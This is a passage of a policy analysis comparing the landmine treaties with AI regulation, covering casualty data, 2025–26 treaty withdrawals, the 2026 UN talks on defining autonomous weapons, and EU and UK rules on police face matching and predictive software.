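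Two assumptions in that calculation are doubtful. The first is that every day is equally dangerous. The first days may be the most dangerous, because an army that scatters mines from the air can't fence them off, and civilians may be fleeing across the same ground. The second is that the timers work as well in war as on a test range. The Pentagon expected about one mine in 10,000 to fail to self-destruct, or about 12 of the roughly 118,000 it used in the 1991 Gulf War. But congressional auditors reported in 2002 that a contractor had found nearly 2,000 unexploded American mines in one sector of Kuwait. Many had probably been disabled when their batteries ran down, which is how the back-up is meant to work, but someone still had to remove them.

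The argument also depends on who lays the mines. A well-funded army can buy reliable timers, but a militia packing explosives into a plastic container probably won't fit any. A rule that allowed only mines with reliable timers would also have let rich armies keep a weapon that poorer ones had to give up, which would have made it hard to persuade the countries with the most victims to accept the rule.

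In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. American officials said the mines ran on batteries and would become inert within weeks at most. ICBL notes that the announcements did not specify the types or quantities of mines, which makes that assurance hard to check. The transfers also contradicted the administration's 2022 policy and seemingly reversed an export moratorium in force since 1992.

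### Casualties since 1999

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 165,724 casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war between 1999 and 2024. Explosive remnants are shells, grenades and bomblets that failed to explode or that armies left behind. Of the casualties, 47,904 people died and 113,595 survived their injuries. The records do not show whether the other 4,225 survived.

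According to the campaign's initial counts, yearly casualties fell from about 9,200 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013. They rose to more than 8,600 in 2016, during wars in Afghanistan, Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. The next table shows the totals for 2020 to 2024 and the casualties from two kinds of mine.

| Year | All recorded casualties | From factory-made anti-personnel mines | From improvised mines |
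|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,093 | 439 | 2,126 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 414 | 1,741 |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 628 | 1,517 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 833 | 2,071 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 1,540 | 2,077 |

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, which the campaign published on 24 November, lists at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearing charity MAG, puts the increase over 2024 at 10%. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a news report in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad, gives 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. The other 44 were either killed or injured, but nobody recorded which. About 84% of the victims were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

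Mines caused 4,535 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, or 72%, though news reports often describe all of these people as landmine victims. Improvised mines caused 33% of all casualties, factory-made anti-personnel mines 25%, mines of an unspecified type 12%, and anti-vehicle mines 3%. Explosive remnants, including cluster bomblets, caused about 24%, and unidentified devices caused the rest.

If mines caused the same share of casualties in 2025, they killed or injured about 5,000 people. Their share may have been lower, because much of the increase was in Syria, where returning families also find shells and grenades in their homes and fields. Children are especially likely to pick these up, and in 2024 they made up three-quarters of the explosive-remnant victims whose age ICBL knew.

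ICBL campaigns for the mine ban and also counts mine casualties, so it is useful to check its figures against outside counts. For Ukraine in 2024, it recorded 293 casualties and the UN human rights office recorded 283. For Yemen, the campaign recorded 265 casualties and a separate monitoring project recorded 260 civilian casualties. The campaign concludes from this agreement that all the counts rely on the same poor data and miss many of the same people.

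The count for a given year can also change greatly within months. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for the previous year. By November the figure was 1,891. Small changes from one year to the next therefore mean little, especially when Myanmar, one of the worst-affected countries, is at war and has no working system for recording injuries.

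### Withdrawals and new mines

For most of its history, the Mine Ban Treaty only gained members, but in 2025 five countries gave notice that they were leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026, and it now has 162 members.

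The governments of the five countries, all near Russia, cited the region's worsening security, but some of their armed forces had been less convinced. ICBL quotes Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, saying in January 2024 that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave the treaty. Finland's military wrote in 2022 that it did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. Military advice can properly change when the danger does, and all three assessments predate the decisions to leave, though two were made within about 14 months of them.

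Some of the five are now planning large stocks. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to produce a million from 2028 (Teknisk Ukeblad). Clearance teams destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). If Poland laid its whole stock, clearing it at that rate would take about 130 years. Poland may never lay the mines, and an army with good maps of its own minefields can clear them much faster than a charity without maps. The five countries also remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so they must still meet its technical standards or fence their minefields.

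Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations under the treaty without leaving it. It notified the UN in July 2025, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change in the circumstances under which it had joined. ICBL replies that the treaty was written for wartime, does not allow suspension, and does not let a country leave during an armed conflict. The legal argument is persuasive, but Ukraine's position is still harsh, because Russia never joined the treaty and has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine on Ukrainian land. ICBL also found signs that Ukraine has used and produced such mines, though the scale is unclear.

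Armies and militias still lay mines elsewhere. In Myanmar, the armed forces have used them every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999, and the groups fighting them use mines too. In ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a co-author of the 2026 survey says that almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. The survey also found new use by North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen countries. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the treaty, of laying mines along their border. After a Thai soldier lost a leg, the two countries fought for four days. Cambodia denies the accusation and says the mines were old, but a mine expert who examined pictures of them told Reuters that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

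### How much of the fall was due to the ban

The ICRC credits the Mine Ban Treaty with a "vast decrease" in mine victims. Casualties fell by nearly two-thirds between 1999 and 2013, but wars also ended and clearance teams removed mines over the same period. Casualties may have been even higher before 1999. Campaigners in the 1990s often quoted a figure of 26,000 a year, which was a rough estimate.

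A simple model shows why the totals alone cannot separate these causes. Let M be the number of live mines in a country, L the number laid in a year, C the number cleared, and r the yearly casualties for each live mine. Then

next year's M = M + L − C, and casualties = r × M.

In a hypothetical country with 200,000 mines and an r of one in 400, mines kill or injure 500 people a year. If the army lays 20,000 mines a year and teams clear 10,000, the country has 300,000 mines after ten years and 750 casualties a year. If the army stops laying mines and clearance continues at the same rate, the country has 100,000 mines after ten years and 250 casualties a year. The result is the same whether the army stops because its government signed a treaty or because it won the war.

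Colombia's experience suggests how much peace can reduce mine casualties. The country has been a member of the treaty since 2001, but guerrillas, who had made no such commitment, went on laying mines. Yearly casualties peaked at more than 1,200 in 2006, when Colombia was already a member, and fell to about 60 in 2017, the year after the government's peace deal with the largest guerrilla group.

Casualties can also rise for a time after fighting ends, because r rises when people go home. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syrians returned to towns and farmland full of explosives, and casualties there rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. A co-author of the campaign's survey called this a "post-war crisis" in ABC News.

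Myanmar and Syria account for most of the recent increase in the world casualty total. Between 2022 and 2024, the total rose by 1,570 and Myanmar's casualties rose by 1,484. Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose by 650 and Syria's by 587. Neither country had joined the treaty. The European withdrawals can't have contributed much, since the first three took effect in the last week of 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the 2025 toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is fair for Myanmar and Ukraine, but Finland's production is only planned for 2028 and can't have added to the toll.

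Comparing members with non-members doesn't settle the matter either. The 31 countries outside the treaty had 54% of all casualties in 2024, but they include China, India and the United States and have about half of the world's people, so the casualty rate per person was about the same in both groups. The countries that joined may also have been the ones with the least use for mines.

The treaty's effect is easier to see in the supply of mines. According to the ICBL, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by late 2025 the campaign listed only 12 current or possible future producers, four of which appeared to be active. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and is now preparing to make a million more. It evidently would have kept its mines had it not joined, so the treaty did reduce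 its arsenal. But Finland was at peace, so destroying them probably saved few lives there.

Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are the closest we have to a direct measure of the treaty's effect, because the treaty could most easily reach factories and government stockpiles. In 2021 these mines caused 414 of 5,544 recorded casualties, or 7%, as one would expect if the ban had cut off the supply. Improvised mines caused more than four times as many. Armed groups that could not buy mines had made their own, which is a warning about other cheap devices. Casualties from factory-made mines later rose to 1,540, the highest figure since 2011, as armies outside the treaty laid them on a large scale.

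The treaty is partly responsible for mine clearance as well. Charities were clearing mines before it existed, and the United States, which has never joined, was one of the three largest donors in 2024. But members must clear their land by a deadline, and the ICBL (2025) counts 31 that have finished since 1999. Croatia has now finished too, but it took almost 30 years, and 26 of the 32 countries with a current deadline have been clearing mines for 20 years or more.

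Clearance also slowed in 2025. Teams in 22 member states cleared 388.3 square kilometres, 18% less than the year before, according to the campaign's figures in Teknisk Ukeblad. Norwegian People's Aid, which counts differently, reports a worldwide fall of just over 7%.

The treaty probably reduced casualties by shrinking stockpiles, ending most of the trade and obliging governments to clear their land. Any estimate of how much it helped is a guess, because the end of several long wars could account for a large part of the fall in casualties. New wars have since reversed much of that fall.

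### Where the comparison with AI holds

The mine treaties show that governments can regulate a dangerous device without measuring its intelligence. A customs officer or soldier with basic training can usually tell whether a mine is the kind a person would set off. Regulators could write a similar rule for a gun turret that fires at anyone who comes near, however simple its software, without testing its general ability.

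Small incidents involving mines can also add up to harm on a very large scale. A mine usually injures one person or a few, so almost none of the 165,724 casualties came from incidents that would meet California's single-incident test, but states still acted in response to the total.

AI companies, like governments, also find it hard to hold back alone. The five European governments left the mine treaty because Russia had never joined. Anthropic similarly cited its competitors when it stopped promising to pause on its own. The treaty lasted almost 30 years without a withdrawal even though Russia, China and the United States stayed out, which suggests that a rule can do some good even if some countries don't join. The withdrawals suggest that members are most likely to leave when they feel most threatened.

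### Where it breaks down

The table compares anti-personnel mines at the time of the ban with face matching and frontier models today.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Face matching | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of serious harm | Thousands of deaths and amputations | Known wrongful arrests, at an unknown rate | For the worst harms, mostly forecasts |
| Main users of concern | Armies and armed groups | Police forces | Anyone with access, and the developers themselves |
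| Makers | Dozens of states, and militias | Many companies | A small group of companies |
| Harmless uses | Almost none | Many | Very many |
| What inspectors can count | Stockpiles and minefields | Searches, if the police keep logs | Large data centres and training runs |

When states banned anti-personnel mines, surgeons had been treating the victims for decades. Developers test frontier models for dangers that may never have hurt anybody, so they cannot wait for a casualty count. Blinding lasers are a closer parallel for a danger that people can foresee. States banned them in 1995, before any army had used them on a battlefield, and the ICRC ranks that ban among the most successful because no army had yet come to depend on the weapon. But diplomats could define blinding lasers by one specific injury, and it is much harder to define a model that way when it can write both poems and computer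 viruses.

The makers differ as well. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a government can address most of the risk by putting duties on them, at least until training becomes cheaper. This could never have worked for mines, because dozens of countries produced them and a militia can build one from fertiliser and a plastic jug. Face-matching software is closer to mines, since so many companies sell it. That favours rules for the police forces that use it, just as the mine treaty puts duties on states rather than manufacturers.

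The harmless uses of simple software are a bigger obstacle to copying the mine ban. Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a device that explodes underfoot, so banning everything that fits the definition takes away nothing civilians need. But a ban on every program that compares two faces would stop people unlocking their phones with their faces. To restrict face matching, a legislature would have to write a use-based rule, such as one prohibiting arrests based on a match alone, and then rely on the police to record honestly why they arrested people.

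Most armies gave up anti-personnel mines when they had other ways to defend a border, as the Latvian commander's remark suggests. Police forces may find it about as easy to give up a gunshot detector that rarely leads them to a gun. Companies and governments are unlikely to give up frontier models as easily, because the models bring in billions of dollars and have no obvious substitute.

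## Whether simple weapons count in the autonomous weapons talks

Each of the mine treaties covers a narrow class of device. Since 2014, states have been discussing a much wider class, autonomous weapon systems, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the 1980 and 1996 protocols on mines. They have had to decide whether the same rule should apply to a pressure-plate mine and a drone that searches for tanks, since both can kill without an operator choosing the victim. In 2026 they agreed on a description based on what a weapon does, with no minimum level of sophistication, but they did not settle whether it covers mines.

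### Three functions or two

Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention, whether or not it uses AI. This includes mines, guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. A weapon that only steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, does not count. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), also gives mines as an example of weapons with autonomous functions.

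Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, has almost the same definition but treats mines differently. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) traces the ICRC's concept back to this American one. Both the 2012 directive and its 2023 revision exempt mines by name, so mines do not need the senior review that the directive requires for many other autonomous weapons. The exemption suggests that a mine would otherwise fit the definition, but does not prove it, because the directive also exempts unguided munitions, which do not select targets.

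The states' expert group added another function. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from December of that year, a lethal autonomous weapon system can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Three clauses qualify this:

- A system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.
- It still counts if an army can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.
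- States may later change the description or exclude "certain types of systems".

The word "identify" had been added to and removed from successive drafts. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told observers in January 2026 that he had restored it and added the clause on parameters to ease fears that the word would narrow the scope. Some observers were not reassured, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Norway later called its acceptance of the word "a big concession", because identification had previously been an alternative, but a weapon now had to perform all three functions to fall within the scope.

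Whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what "identify" means. If it means detecting something that fits a target profile, a pressure plate that gives way at 10 kilograms identifies its targets. If it means recognising what the thing is, the plate doesn't identify them, because it responds the same way to a soldier and a goat. A sea mine that responds to the engine noise of one class of warship would probably qualify under either reading, so the stricter reading would exempt the crudest weapons because they can't tell targets apart.

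South Africa proposed going further and writing "positively identify", which it thought would add certainty and help with accountability. Norway agreed that weapons should be able to identify targets positively but objected to putting this in the definition. It argued that if a weapon cannot do so, there is "all the more reason to be concerned". The exchange appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate on 31 August. Norway was right to want the requirement kept out of the definition. A minimum standard of accuracy makes sense as a condition for using a weapon, but if the rules covered only weapons that met it, developers could avoid them by building worse sensors.

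### What "capable" means in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the expert group's final report contains the agreed description. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put his understanding of the paragraph on record before the group adopted the report in September 2026. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that neither what a weapon was designed for nor its primary function matters.

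"Capable" means something different in paragraph 25 than in a company's safety framework, where a capability threshold triggers strict duties at a certain level of skill. An official applying paragraph 25 would only have to establish that a weapon can perform the listed functions without an operator, however well or badly it performs them. Chile made a similar point in the August debate when it stressed that the description was not restricted to systems that include AI.

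India and Israel wanted "designed to" instead. They had good precedents, since the Mine Ban Treaty covers mines designed for a person to set off. Rosert and Sauer recount that in 1995 the United States also won agreement to limit the ban on blinding lasers to weapons designed to blind. But Switzerland warned that the change would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose, and Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". The capability wording is safer for a weapon with several modes, because a manufacturer cannot exclude a gun turret that can fire on its own by advertising it as remotely operated.

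Several states also wanted the description to mention killing. The United States, India and Israel proposed "with lethal force", and Russia proposed "causing death to a person". Russia's wording could have excluded many mines, which often contain only enough explosive to destroy a foot. Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it. The chair kept the existing approach, under which a weapon does not have to kill anyone to count.

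### Who chooses the target

The longest argument in August was about weapons that a person aims. Many armies already use "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target the operator has chosen, and some governments did not want new rules for them. Paragraph 25 therefore excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target" or "specific group of targets".

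Pakistan feared that this exclusion would leave little for the description to cover, because armies usually describe groups of targets by their characteristics. Suppose an officer releases a loitering munition to attack any tank within 400 square kilometres. If "the tanks in this area" were a specific group, the munition would fall outside the description, although nobody had chosen which tank to hit. Under the chair's statement, a category of targets like this does not count as a specific group. The group must be something like a particular formation that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a column of 12 tanks on a certain road.

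Brazil had another concern, which the chair's statement did not address. A munition sent against that column might search for hours, and by the time it attacks, the tanks may be in a village. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. Switzerland supported the idea, and Norway thought it promising.

Neither version of the exclusion would apply to a mine. The soldier who buries it knows roughly where it will explode but not who will step on it or when. The engineer who set the trigger at 10 kilograms determined only a characteristic of potential targets, which is also not enough to exclude a weapon.

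### No agreed answer on mines

No delegation mentioned mines in that morning's debate, although the wording under discussion raised the question of whether they count. China came closest when it argued that the talks should leave out technologies that "have existed for long" and conventional weapons that international law already regulates. Mines meet both conditions. But paragraph 25 contains no such exclusion, only a clause that lets states exclude or include certain types of system later.

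| Text | What the weapon does without an operator | Main exclusions | Pressure-plate mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC position | Selects and engages | Weapons aimed at a target a person has chosen | In |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012 and 2023) | Selects and engages | Mines and several other weapons, by name | Exempt |
| December 2025 draft | Identifies, selects and engages | None yet, but states may add some | Depends on "identify" |
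| Paragraph 25 (2026) | Identifies, selects and engages | Weapons for which personnel determine the specific target or group | Depends on "identify" |

If the description became part of a treaty, including mines would affect which ones states could use. Under the December draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time or that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. An anti-vehicle mine with a reliable timer might meet these requirements, but an anti-personnel mine would not, even with such a timer, because its targets are people.

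That restriction to objects was in dispute. The ICRC complained in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, that the draft no longer limited the types of target. It proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, a phrase from the mine treaties. But the ban would apply only to weapons that fit paragraph 25, so it would not cover a pressure plate if a court read "identify" strictly.

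For anti-personnel mines, this would matter mostly in countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty. A crude gun turret that fires at anything warm is a harder case. It is not a mine, because it fires bullets instead of exploding, and on a strict reading of "identify" it might not be an autonomous weapon either. The general laws of war would still apply to it, but the special rules for mines and for autonomous weapons might not.

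### The November 2026 conference

States agreed on a description but not on a treaty. Even the September report was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the predictability and reliability of weapons. By then, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority.

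The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Decisions there require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block one. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the main positions were as follows:

- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia** raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.
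- **A majority of participating governments** replied that nobody had written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol.
- **The ICRC** wanted a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and afterwards regretted that the conference had not agreed one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way in stages. Over the last two days, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became a proposal for a "framework protocol", then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and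 restrictions" had been removed.

The expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. That fairly describes what he could achieve, but Russia and the United States can still use the same rule to block a binding protocol in 2028.

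### Rosert and Sauer on the mine ban as a model

Rosert and Sauer warned in 2020 that the campaign against autonomous weapons was following the mine ban too closely. Campaigners against mines had a recognisable object, photographs of amputees and a simple message. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on for some tasks and off for others, and an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic injury. The argument that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians is weaker than it was for mines, because better technology might one day make them better at this than weapons under human control.

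Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. Campaigners should rely more on the argument that letting machines decide whom to kill violates human dignity. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They should also stay within the convention but challenge its consensus rule and press for majority votes.

The ICRC is more hopeful, and treats the bans on mines and blinding lasers as models for a new treaty. Its proposals avoid part of Rosert and Sauer's objection because they would not ban autonomy as such. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and limit where and when armies may use the rest, and against which targets. Targeting people is a much clearer criterion than autonomy, though an inspector could still struggle to tell whether a turret's software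 was set to fire at people or only at drones.

Later events support much of Rosert and Sauer's advice. The drafts of 2025 and 2026 put human judgement and control near the centre, and the consensus rule proved to be the obstacle. But majority voting would not easily have solved the problem. The mine treaty's negotiators could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Under that rule, two-thirds of the 128 parties to these talks would be 86, and only 70 had declared support for negotiations by September, so the proposal would have needed more votes or many abstentions. Russia also seems unlikely to have accepted a vote it could lose, since it blocked the November conference's agenda on the first day.

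Løvold concludes that states serious about the issue will have to negotiate elsewhere, as the supporters of the mine ban did. Those states could then write stronger rules without Russia's consent, but the rules would not bind Russia.

### Coverage and agreement

If a rule is based on what a weapon does, a government cannot avoid it by replacing a neural network with a heat sensor, and lawyers can apply it without arguing about what counts as AI. Such a rule also lasts longer than a list of technologies, which is why France wanted a broad, technologically neutral description.

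But the same wording also covers weapons that governments value and hardly anyone wants to restrict, such as a ship's automatic defences against missiles. Norway saw no problem in including them, because it thought they raised no particular concerns about human judgement and control. It also thought states would find it easier to narrow a broad description later than to widen a narrow one. Other governments wanted to settle the exclusions first, and negotiators spent much of August trying to write one for guided missiles that would not also exempt drones that search for targets.

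States may have accepted such broad wording partly because it doesn't yet impose any duties on them. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Once the description carries duties, governments will have more reason to dispute which weapons it covers, and they could use the clause allowing later exclusions to remove mines.

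A narrower definition would not necessarily have produced a treaty. A week after the expert group finished, Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. That objection would apply equally to a treaty limited to the most advanced AI weapons. In November, the final dispute was over whether to negotiate prohibitions at all, not over whether simple weapons should count.

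## Whether other rules catch what thresholds leave out

Defenders of capability thresholds expect other laws to deal with simple systems. Many laws in Europe, Britain and the United States do cover such systems, but a large share of them exempt the police or military, or have no authority that enforces them.

### The EU's bans on police uses

The EU's AI Act is meant to cover both frontier models and police software. It has a systemic-risk tier, bans some uses of AI, and sets duties for uses it classes as high-risk.

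Police may not use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "solely" on the basis of profiling or personality traits, according to the law firm Freshfields. They may use it to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A list like Chicago's, with scores calculated only from age and arrest records, would probably break the ban. But if a detective already had a witness who tied a man on the list to a shooting, police could lawfully use his score to support the case against him. Software like PredPol generally falls outside the ban because it assesses places rather than people.

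The Act also bans live face matching by police in public places, with three exceptions. *Article 5* allows it where strictly necessary to:

1. search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
3. find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

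A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, and police may look only for specifically targeted people. London's deployments use watchlists of thousands, so they would probably fail that last requirement.

Police can avoid the AI Act's ban on live face matching by recording a crowd and searching the pictures afterwards. In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face matching against people at banned Pride events. A European Commission spokesperson said the plan's legality would depend on whether the matching was live or retrospective, according to Biometric Update. Yet a marcher fined a week later suffers much the same harm as one stopped on the day. In September 2025, three civil liberties groups asked the Commission to take Hungary to court, arguing that the Hungarian law did allow live matching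 (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)).

Legislators can add to the bans. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces a ban that took effect on 2 December. The ban covers AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. DeepNude, the single-purpose app in Puri's study, would have broken this rule, although no frontier threshold would have caught it.

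### High-risk duties and the definition of AI

Police can use many other systems if they and the makers meet the Act's high-risk duties. These include face matching, software that estimates whether someone will commit a crime or become a victim of one, and tools that profile people during an investigation. Makers must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Police must assign trained staff to that oversight and assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system.

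Some of these duties have exceptions for police. Two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt law enforcement if it considers this requirement disproportionate. Police also need approval from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours to search stored pictures for a suspect, unless they are first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception would probably have covered the search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, since they had a picture of the thief. The Act forbids police to make a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based on a match alone, but Detroit had a similar rule when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff after a match and a lineup.

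A gunshot detector appears to fall outside the high-risk list, because it assesses sounds and the list mostly covers assessments of people. Reading licence plates does not by itself put a system on the list either.

Simpler software may fall outside the Act entirely. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that follow rules written entirely by people. That may exclude software like Robodebt, which divided a number by 26, and the Xinjiang app, whose known rules were mostly if-then statements. The Act would cover a neural network that ranked suspects, but not a points formula that ranked the same suspects using weights a police analyst chose by hand. So even the EU's use-based rules require a minimum level of sophistication, though it is far lower than a frontier threshold.

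### Armies and security services

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the text that Mishcon de Reya publishes, this exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor. According to the preamble in DATUREX's copy, a system sold for policing also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. A government might therefore avoid the Act by describing the surveillance of a protest as a matter of national security, although a court may not accept that description.

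Lists of people can be deadlier when armies use them than when police do. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. In both accounts, a person approves the target, so such a list would probably fall outside the description of autonomous weapons that states agreed in 2026. The general laws of war would apply, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether officers had obeyed them.

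### Delays and enforcement

The police duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the same date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

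The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a fair reason not to enforce vague duties, but the delay leaves people without the protection those duties would give for another 16 months. The wait could be longer for some older systems, because the AI Act's original text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

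The rules for general-purpose models have moved faster. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the Commission sent its first information requests on 1 September, to more than 30 companies.

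The bans on police uses have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to punish violations since August 2025. About a year after the bans began, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action over them. Enforcement is split among many national bodies, and each country decides to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies such as the police. There may be no cases because police forces stopped doing what the Act forbids, but nobody can confirm that without published inspections.

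### Data protection law and simple lists

Older European laws sometimes apply to systems that the AI Act misses. The Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of more than 270,000 people whom it suspected of fraud, often with little reason. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €3.7 million for handling their data unlawfully. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview AI, a face-matching service built on pictures from the internet. Neither regulator had to establish how capable the software was.

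These cases are the best evidence against the claim that other rules leave a gap, since in both an authority enforced a law covering simple systems against the state. But the Dutch blacklist ran for more than six years before officials switched it off in 2020, and a fine paid out of taxes may do little to deter a public body. Data protection law also hardly applies to a gunshot sensor that sends officers to a street without recording anyone's identity.

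### British courts and live face matching

England and Wales have no law written specifically for police face matching, so courts have had to decide whether general rules on privacy, data and equality are enough. They reached different results for two police forces.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after he passed close to its cameras. The force had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments, against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. In Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), he won on three of his five grounds:

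- **Privacy:** officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- **Data protection:** the force had wrongly written its impact assessment on the basis that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy.
- **Equality:** it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the potential benefits against the effect on Bridges himself, which they considered minor. Weighing only the effect on one person favours a system that affects each of half a million people slightly.

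The equality ruling required police to look for bias but not to eliminate it, and a duty like that offers little protection. Forces later lobbied successfully to keep searching custody photographs with software they knew to be biased.

In February 2024, a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch challenged London's policy and lost in the High Court in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The judges found that the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough by permitting three kinds of deployment, setting rules for watchlists and requiring approval by senior officers.

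The ruling was narrower than some headlines implied. The judges reviewed a policy from September 2024, seven months after the stop, so they did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke the equality duty. The decision was due to go to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

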